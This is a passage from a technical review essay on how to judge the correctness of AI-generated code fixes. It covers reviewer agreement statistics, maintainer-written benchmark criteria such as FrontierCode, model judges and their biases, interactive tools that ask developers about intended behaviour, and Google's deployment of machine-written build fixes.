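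The merge scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test-based scores, but METR considers this weak evidence. When it kept only the models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. All five models are now old, so the study can't show how large the gap is for current ones.

Reviewers had many objections to the SWE-bench changes in METR's study, even though the developer fixes in its sample changed only about 17 lines on average. Fixes for compilation errors are often short too, but they may not draw fewer objections for that reason.

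### How often reviewers agree

Each maintainer in METR's study reviewed a different set of changes, so the results don't show whether a second maintainer would have made the same decisions. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018) measured this kind of agreement among 35 professional developers. They judged 189 fixes that eight early repair tools had produced for bugs in Java programs that already ran. Five developers compared each fix with the one written by the program's own developers and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the two were semantically equivalent.

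All five agreed on 118 of the 189 fixes, or 62%. They called 95 of these wrong and 23 right. A majority agreed on all but two of the 189.

Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of fixes on which two reviewers agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two reviewers each rejected 80% of fixes at random, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of them. For reviewers who reject fixes at the same rate but agree on 90% of them, kappa is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. Pairs of reviewers in Le and colleagues' study had an average kappa of 0.691, which counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale.

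The reviewers disagreed more about right fixes than about wrong ones. Of the 35 fixes that a majority called right, 12 had at least one reviewer who called them wrong. Of the 152 that a majority called wrong, only 20 had a reviewer who called them right. This makes sense because a reviewer needs only one input on which two programs differ to show that they are not equivalent, but has to be confident about every input to say that they are.

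In Wang and colleagues' study, undergraduates working in groups of three compared Java fixes with the developers' own and were unanimous on 153 of 174 (88%). That doesn't make them better judges than the professionals, because three people are more likely to be unanimous than five. If each reviewer independently gave the usual answer 91% of the time, five would be unanimous on about 62% of fixes and three on about 75%. The students also had an easier set, since the people who built the tools had already labelled all the fixes correct.

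Le and colleagues also compared the majority's answers with labels from researchers who had built some of the repair tools. The two matched for 89% of the fixes. Of the 43 fixes the researchers had labelled correct, the independent majority judged 10 to be wrong. The majority accepted only two fixes that the researchers had rejected. When the two disagreed, the researchers' labels therefore mostly favoured the repair tools, which is a reason for caution about studies such as RustAssistant's, where the researchers graded their own tool.

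### What disagreement shows

Reviewers may disagree because one made a mistake, because they lacked information, or because the question has no single answer. Le and colleagues have a little evidence on which of these is common. They emailed 11 reviewers who had voted against the majority and asked them to look at the fix again, without telling them they had been in the minority. Eight replied, and five of those switched to the majority's answer.

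Those five disagreements were probably slips. Of the other three reviewers, one was unsure about a complicated expression, which more time or information might have cleared up. Another objected to a small difference that other people might ignore, and the third accepted a fix because its purpose seemed similar to the developer's. More information would probably not have settled those two cases, because the reviewers disagreed about how closely a fix must match the developer's.

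Eight replies are too few to estimate proportions. Le and colleagues also didn't ask anyone in the majority to look again, and some of those reviewers might have changed their minds too.

Adding reviewers helps with slips, since a majority vote removes most of them. It helps much less when the reviewers all lack the same information. Five reviewers who have never heard of the shop's refund policy could unanimously accept fix B, but their agreement would show only that they had made the same assumption. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about the 35 developers, who had not worked on the projects they were judging. The 35 developers' consensus is an outside opinion and does not directly show what the projects' own developers wanted but never wrote down.

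If the question has no single answer, forcing one hides useful information. Suppose three reviewers would accept fix F and two would refuse it because of the wildcard. An evaluator who records only "accepted" omits that all five thought the fix handled refunds correctly. Asking about behaviour and quality separately would be better, as METR did when it asked maintainers for their reasons.

### FrontierCode: writing the maintainer's judgement down

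Human review is too slow to repeat for every new model. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to collect maintainers' judgement once and apply it automatically. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers built tasks from their own projects and wrote criteria for a mergeable solution, spending over 40 hours on each task. The tasks cover general programming and do not specifically test repairs of compilation errors.

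Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. Others, such as readability, only affect the score. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Software checks the criteria by running tests and build commands, measuring the size and location of the edit, and asking a language model about style and design.

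In one task, the maintainer of a C++ project wanted every warning to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error stream. The program printed the same text as the maintainer's preferred version, so comparing their behaviour would not distinguish them. But if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer had made this a blocker. The wildcard in fix F has the same kind of flaw.

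FrontierCode checks the tests that a model writes by running them on the original code, where they must fail. As with FAIL_TO_PASS tests, this check is useless if the original code doesn't compile, because every test fails. FrontierCode also uses a language model to adapt the benchmark's tests to a solution, for instance when the solution gives a function a different name. This would avoid rejecting a good fix in Rust or C++ over a name, but the model might also adapt a test that failed because of a real fault.

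The maintainers checked the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then by writing a valid solution unlike the expected one to see if it failed. The post states that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but it describes these errors in one place as false acceptances and in another as both false acceptances and false rejections. SWE-Bench Pro is also a weak basis for comparison, since OpenAI considers about 30% of its problems broken. Cognition does not plan to publish the tasks because models could then train on them, but this also makes the criteria hard for outsiders to check.

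### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. It gives more weight to thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the instructions don't state but that a model can infer from them and the code. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough solution fixes both.

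The new version separates the models much more clearly than its predecessor, FrontierCode 1.1:

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The gap between the first and last of these models grew from about 10 points to 28. This may be because some models are much better than others at inferring what a maintainer wants. But the tasks also require larger changes, so the scores don't show how much of the gap comes from the unstated requirements.

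In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1%, the highest in the company's comparison. The score measures how well the model's solutions met criteria that maintainers had written in advance. No maintainer read the solutions as part of the scoring. The score is also different from the share of solutions that a maintainer would merge. That share must be at least 49.1%, because a solution that clears every blocker scores at most 100% and any other scores zero, but it could be a good deal higher. If the solutions that cleared the blockers averaged 80%, for example, about 61% of all solutions would have cleared them.

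The developers' own fixes often fell short too. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because reviews kept finding edge cases the original had missed. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the project after human review. This fits METR's finding that maintainers refused a third of the old developer fixes, and suggests that some of those refusals may have been justified.

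### What a model judge sees

FrontierCode uses a language model to judge only some of its criteria. Other studies let a model decide whether the whole fix is right. These judges answer different questions because they receive different information:

| Judge | What it sees | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| AkiraRust's agent | The repaired code | Whether the code does what the developer probably wanted |
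| CCrepairBench's judge | The broken program, the error message and the fix | Whether the fix is genuine |
| Kimi K2.5, in Li, Su and colleagues' study | The fix and the essential part of the developer fix | Whether the two are functionally equivalent |
| FrontierCode's model grader | The change and a written criterion | Whether the change meets the criterion |

A capable model judging fix B from only the broken version of `balance` and the compiler's message would probably reject it, because shops don't usually charge people for refunded orders. But that is a guess, and it would be wrong for a shop that keeps a restocking fee. If the model also sees the developer's fix A, it no longer has to guess, though it may reject a good fix for differing from A. A written criterion such as "a refunded customer owes nothing" avoids both problems, but someone has to know the policy and write it down.

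A more capable model can reason better about the code it sees, but it can't recover a decision that the code doesn't contain.

### Measuring a judge against people

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with labels from people or from tests. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match, but it can be misleading when most fixes are wrong. Wu and colleagues describe a collection of 1,988 fixes to Java programs that had passed their tests, of which people had labelled only 83 correct. A judge that rejected every fix would be useless but 95.8% accurate on this collection, while its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero.

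It is more informative to report the share of right fixes that the judge accepts and the share of wrong fixes that it accepts. These two rates, which are missing for *CCrepairBench*'s judge, are *s* and *f* in the formula for METR's adjustment. With them, the formula gives the true share of right fixes from the share of all fixes that the judge accepted.

Measuring these rates also requires a large and varied sample. Wu and colleagues give the example of PATCH-SIM, a tool that judges fixes by comparing how programs run before and after them. It accepted all 29 correct fixes in one set, but in the same study it rejected 16 of 194 fixes written by developers, or 8.2%. A tool with that error rate would accept 29 correct fixes in a row about 8% of the time. PATCH-SIM is not a language model, but evaluators can run the same check on any judge, as METR in effect did with its maintainers.

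The order in which a model judge sees two answers can affect its choice between them. Model judges also tend to favour longer answers and text written by the same model or a similar one. In code review, a confident explanation attached to a fix could also bias the judge. An evaluator can reduce these problems by running each comparison in both orders, hiding the explanation and using a judge from a different AI developer. These steps won't help if the judge and the model that wrote the fix misinterpret the task in the same way. The same problem can occur when one model writes both a fix and its test.

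### How good the best judges are

Some researchers train a small model to classify fixes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation*, trained more than 500 such classifiers on 2,274 labelled fixes for bugs in Java programs, all of which had passed their tests. Each classifier received the code as a list of features, a sequence of tokens, a syntax tree or a graph that also records how data moves through the program. The best graph-based classifier was 83.73% accurate. A classifier that used syntax trees caught about 87% of the overfitting fixes.

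These results may not hold for other kinds of fix. The fixes came from over 30 repair tools but only one collection of bugs. Wu and colleagues report that other researchers tried nine earlier checkers on the collection with 83 correct fixes, and the learned classifiers did worse there than on the fixes used to develop them. Fixes to compilation errors would differ more, because the code doesn't run before the fix.

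General-purpose models have scored higher on a narrower question. *Agentic Code Reasoning* tested whether a model could tell, without running any code, if two fixes would pass and fail the same tests. When the model had to write down its assumptions and trace what each fix does before answering, its accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on selected examples, and it reached 93% on fixes that coding agents had written.

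A language model that judges fixes by predicting test results can be accurate enough to be useful where running the tests is slow or impossible, but it will miss whatever the tests miss.

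## Judging a fix when no developer has written one yet

Most of the accuracy figures in earlier sections come from errors that a developer had already fixed, so evaluators could compare each AI-written fix with the developer's. A programmer whose build has just broken must decide whether to accept an AI-written fix without that comparison. Wu and colleagues call the first task benchmark auditing and the second prospective validation. They want researchers who measure accuracy against a developer's fix to report the result as benchmark auditing.

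### Why accuracy on past errors does not carry over

A tool's record on past errors gives a rough first estimate of the chance that a new fix is correct. On ComBench, experts judged 82 of GPT-5's 146 compiling fixes correct, so a programmer might start at about 56% for a compiling fix from that model to a similar error. But that estimate is the same for fix A and fix B to `balance`. The experts could tell good fixes from bad ones because they had the developer's version. GPT-5 also benefited from hindsight, since it received every file that the developer's fix changed.

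Some automatic judges need the developer's fix. PatchDiff searches for differences between a proposed fix and the developer's, and Kimi K2.5 decided whether the two were equivalent. Other judges don't need the developer's fix, but their accuracy can differ from one collection of fixes to another. PATCH-SIM accepted all 29 correct fixes in one early test, but Wu and colleagues report that it rejected 3 of the 10 correct fixes it could handle in a later collection. PATCH-SIM would also have no run from before the fix to compare if the program didn't compile.

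Wu and colleagues suggest scoring a judge twice on the same problems, once with the developer's fix and once with only the information available when someone reported the problem. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the judge's accuracy came from hindsight.

### Evidence in the project

The shop has no developer fix and no test for refunds, but its project contains other evidence. Suppose another part of the program emails a payment reminder to anyone who owes money. Suppose a model also proposes a seventh fix, G, which adds the arm `Status::Refunded => price`. Like fix B, G charges refunded customers the full price, but it doesn't use a wildcard.

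| Evidence | What it shows about `balance` | Fixes it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The last version that built, and its tests | Unpaid orders owe the price and paid orders owe nothing | None |
| The author's unfinished change | The program should have a Refunded status | D |
| The compiler's message | No arm covers Refunded | None |
| The code that sends reminders | Refunded customers would get reminders if they owed the price | B and G |
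| A preference for the smallest edit | Nothing about refunds | All except D |
| A preference for naming every status | Nothing about refunds | B and F |

Comparing a fix with the last version that built is the best way to avoid breaking something that used to work. If a fix changes the amount owed on a paid order, the author should ask why. But fix D restores that version exactly, so the comparison will always favour it. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on programs that already ran, in which a repair tool received extra tests based on the faulty program's behaviour. The tool broke less existing behaviour in 16 of 19 relevant cases. The tests did not help it finish incomplete fixes, which improved in two cases and got worse in two.

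The unfinished change gives some evidence of the developer's intent that the old version lacks. Lahiri argues that the intent behind a change includes the existing code and tests as well as the written request. With a compilation error there may be no written request, and the unfinished change may be the closest thing to one. One simple check is whether a fix keeps what the developer has added since the last successful build. Fix D fails this check. But the check would also reject the right fix if the developer had pasted a line into the wrong file and needed to remove it.

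The declarations in the code can also show intent, though a fix sometimes has to change them. In the Stack Overflow program with the shared table, the declared result is a reference to an entry, and Deligiannis and Mehrotra take that to be what the programmer wanted. The accepted answer changes the declaration to use a shared pointer, which still leads to the same entry. A fix that returned a separate copy might also compile, but callers would no longer share the entry.

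Comments and calling code can be even more informative. A comment beside the new status that read "refunded in full, nothing owed" would show what the developer meant, although the compiler doesn't check comments and they can go out of date. The reminder code is weaker evidence because its author wrote it before refunds existed, and the developer may intend to change it next.

It's safer to treat the compiler's suggestion as one more candidate fix than as evidence of what the developer meant. The developer followed the suggestion for `mend`, but for `balance` it leads to fixes B and C, and in the embedded program it replaced a blue light with a red one.

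Preferences, such as one for smaller fixes, can help choose between fixes when the evidence doesn't settle the choice, but they don't show what the developer meant. Wu and colleagues report that Smith and colleagues found that making fixes smaller did not by itself eliminate overfitting.

RustAssistant's designers advise trying the stricter option first. This works well for access to a function, because a developer who starts with `pub(crate)` can open the function to outside programs later without breaking anything. With `const`, the stricter option is harder to undo, because outside programs may come to rely on it.

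### Asking the author

Without the reminder code, nothing in the project would distinguish fix A from fix G. The author could distinguish them in seconds by saying what `balance(Status::Refunded, 50)` should return.

Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, introduced a tool called TiCoder that finds such questions automatically. It was built for writing new Python functions from a description, but the same steps would work for fixes:

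1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
2. The tool runs every test on every candidate.
3. It shows the user the test that best divides the candidates and asks whether the test is right.
4. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, and repeats the process if necessary.

If *n*<sub>+</sub> candidates pass a test and *n*<sub>−</sub> fail it, the test's score is

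*s* = min(*n*<sub>+</sub>, *n*<sub>−</sub>) / max(*n*<sub>+</sub>, *n*<sub>−</sub>)

A test that splits the candidates in half scores 1. Suppose the candidates are fixes A, B, C and E. A test of a paid order scores 0 because all four pass. A test that expects a refunded order at 50 to owe 0 scores 1/2 because A and E pass, B fails, and the formula leaves out C, which crashes on this test.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this on 15 people. The study lists six from industry and nine from academia, although Lahiri later described them as professional developers. Each person did three short tasks, which involved finding the one correct program among five suggestions. For one task, they saw all five suggestions immediately. For the other two, they first answered questions about two tests, and the tool removed the suggestions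 that conflicted with their answers.

| Set-up | Correct answers | Average time | Mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40% | 328 seconds | 45.5 |
| "Is this test right?" | 84% | 284 seconds | 28.0 |
| "What should the result be?" | 64% | 254 seconds | 29.5 |

The rise from 40% to 84% and both reductions in mental load were statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not.

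A wrong answer makes the tool discard every correct program. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, half of the people who had to supply the result said 3 instead of 0, but everyone accepted 0 when the test already showed it. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users must be able to skip a question.

The participants also worked from the researchers' description of each task, so they had to interpret someone else's intent. The developer who wrote `balance` should find the question easier, unless the shop hasn't decided how to handle refunds.

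The researchers also tested TiCoder on larger sets of problems, with a program standing in for the user. One yes-or-no question raised GPT-4-32k's success rate on short Python problems from 67% to 82%. But the simulated user took its answers from the reference solution and never made a mistake, so this figure also depends on already having a correct solution.

### Easier questions and comparisons

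People make fewer mistakes when they can choose between descriptions of behaviour. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that asks multiple-choice questions about a whole class of inputs. For `balance`, it might ask, "If an order has been refunded, does the customer owe nothing, the full price or something else?" The answer covers every price, while a TiCoder test covers only one.

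In a study of 18 computer science students, participants answered 88.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to give the result for a particular input. The tasks involved tables, structured data and images rather than program repairs. Socrates always found the intended program in the automated tests, but the researchers had made sure that it was among the candidates, whereas the candidate fixes for a broken build may not include the one the programmer intended.

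Another approach is to show developers what each candidate does. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Why It's Correct*, built iFix, which runs several fixes to a faulty program and lists the values of the relevant variables side by side. They tested it with 28 participants on programs that already ran. Participants finished 36% faster and succeeded 40% more often than when they inspected the fixes by hand. They also finished 33% faster and succeeded 8% more often than with an earlier tool, described in *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2020), that narrows down the fixes by asking questions.

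If the original program does not compile, iFix's column for it would be empty, but a developer could still see that one fix gives 0 and another gives 50. This comparison matters because a bad suggestion can be worse than none. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which developers who received a plausible but wrong fix had a 65% lower success rate than those who received no fix.

### When every candidate makes the same mistake

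TiCoder can ask a useful question only if its candidate programs behave differently. If every program the model generates treats refunded customers as owing nothing, a shop that keeps a restocking fee will never get the chance to correct that mistake.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often three models settle on a single wrong reading of a programming task. One task was to find the largest value in a list of numbers and text. The models consistently returned the largest number, but the hidden tests expected the largest whole number. This kind of error affected about 3% of the tasks in one standard collection, 11% in another and 32% in a third. Making the task descriptions in the second collection vaguer could raise the rate above 50%.

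Taking more samples shows how consistent a model is, but not whether it is right. To be confident at level 1 − δ that a model gives a different reading less than a share ε of the time, one needs

*k* = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

samples that all agree. With δ and ε both at 5%, that is 59 samples, and all 59 could share the same mistake.

Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, avoids relying on chance disagreement. The model first lists the points that a request leaves open. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs that are meant to differ only there, and software runs both to find an input that separates them. The author picks one of the two results, and the software keeps the point, the input and the chosen result as a permanent check. For `balance`, the record would be:

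- *Open point:* what a refunded customer owes
- *Input:* `balance(Status::Refunded, 50)`
- *Chosen result:* 0

Mitsui tested the method on 40 short Python tasks, each with one open point planted in it. Each of the two models tested found a separating input for 37 tasks. One model produced a usable check of the intended point for 34 tasks, and the other for 36. By comparison, 42.7% of 600 test suites written by models for the same tasks had no test that separated the two readings. Mitsui did not compare the method with TiCoder or measure how much of people's time it takes.

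That time could be considerable. When Mitsui asked a model to review requests for open points, the model always found the planted one, but it typically listed seven points per review. Few developers would answer seven questions to repair one build. A compilation error may make the right question easier to choose, because the compiler has already reported that Refunded has no arm. The error would help much less if the missing decision lay far from the reported line.

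### Build fixes at Google

Google has tested machine-written build fixes on a much larger scale, letting the developer who wrote the code decide whether to accept each one. In *DeepDelta* (2019), Google researchers trained a neural network on the unfinished code changes that turned failing builds into successful ones. *Safely repairing broken builds with ML* (Johnston and Tang, 2024) describes a later system that used Google's records in a similar way. Google keeps a snapshot of the code each time a developer saves a file, so the model could learn from the difference between the first broken snapshot and the first one that built again.

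A snapshot that builds may still be unfinished. A developer may have added a placeholder just to get the program running, so a model trained on these records could learn to do the same. The model proposed fixes based on the current code and the build errors. It did not receive the last version that built, which would have shown what the developer had just changed.

The system filtered out suggestions with common quality or safety problems. The developer then saw a preview of the fix in the code editor and could accept or reject it. Accepted fixes still went through the usual tests and code review.

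Google gave the feature to a random half of its developers for 11 weeks. Compared with the other half, these developers spent about 2% less time actively coding each change and submitted about 2% more changes per week. By April 2024, Google had made the feature available to all its developers, and about 34% of those who had a build failure in a given month applied at least one suggested fix.

Johnston and Tang also looked for harm, and found no evidence that changes with a suggested fix were more likely than others to be withdrawn after causing problems or to fail automated checks for faults such as memory corruption. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than the productivity results, because developers chose when to use the fixes and may have used them mostly in simpler changes.

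The checks would also miss many mistakes about what the developer meant. Fix B, for example, corrupts no memory, and a developer who noticed the wrong bills might correct the function without withdrawing the original change. The results show that the whole process, with its filters, tests and reviews, did no detectable harm, but not how many of the suggested fixes were right.

### Recording the evidence

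A developer who accepts a fix today could at least record why. Wu and colleagues propose a record with five parts. Suppose a coding agent offers fixes A and G, the author answers that a refunded order at 50 should owe nothing, and the agent keeps fix A. The record might look like this:

| Part | Entry for fix A |
|---|---|
| Origin and exposure of the tests | The shop's developers wrote two tests before refunds existed, and the agent could read and run them. The third test comes from the author's answer, which also selected the fix. |
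| Behaviour covered | Unpaid, paid and refunded orders at a price of 50. Nobody checked other prices or the code that calls `balance`. |
| Source of the verdict | The shop's developers and the author supplied the expected results. A model chose the third input. |
| Integrity of the run | The whole project built, and all three tests ran and passed. No test could run before the fix. |
| How the label was decided | The author chose 0 over 50. Nobody else reviewed the fix, and the author has not considered partial refunds. |

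The first part shows that fix A's pass on the third test is not independent evidence, because the agent used that test to choose the fix. Under Wu and colleagues' rules, the pass would not count as independent even if the agent had seen only whether each fix passed. An independent check would need a test that was not used to choose the fix, such as one the author wrote beforehand and kept from the agent.

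The second part shows what remains unchecked. Fix F, with its wildcard, would pass the same three tests, so its record would match fix A's unless someone also tried adding a fourth status.

Wu and colleagues advise against adding up the parts to get a score, because strong evidence in one part does not make up for weak evidence in another. For example, a carefully controlled test run does not help if the expected result is wrong. They also want uncertain verdicts left uncertain rather than turned into a yes or a no.

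Wu and colleagues used the five parts of the proposed record to describe 33 existing studies, but they did not test whether different people would fill it in the same way, or whether it helps reviewers make better decisions or saves them time. Software could fill in most of the entries from its logs, but someone would still have to explain how the final decision was made. That work may not be worthwhile for quick repairs, and half of C++ build errors take developers no more than about five minutes to fix.
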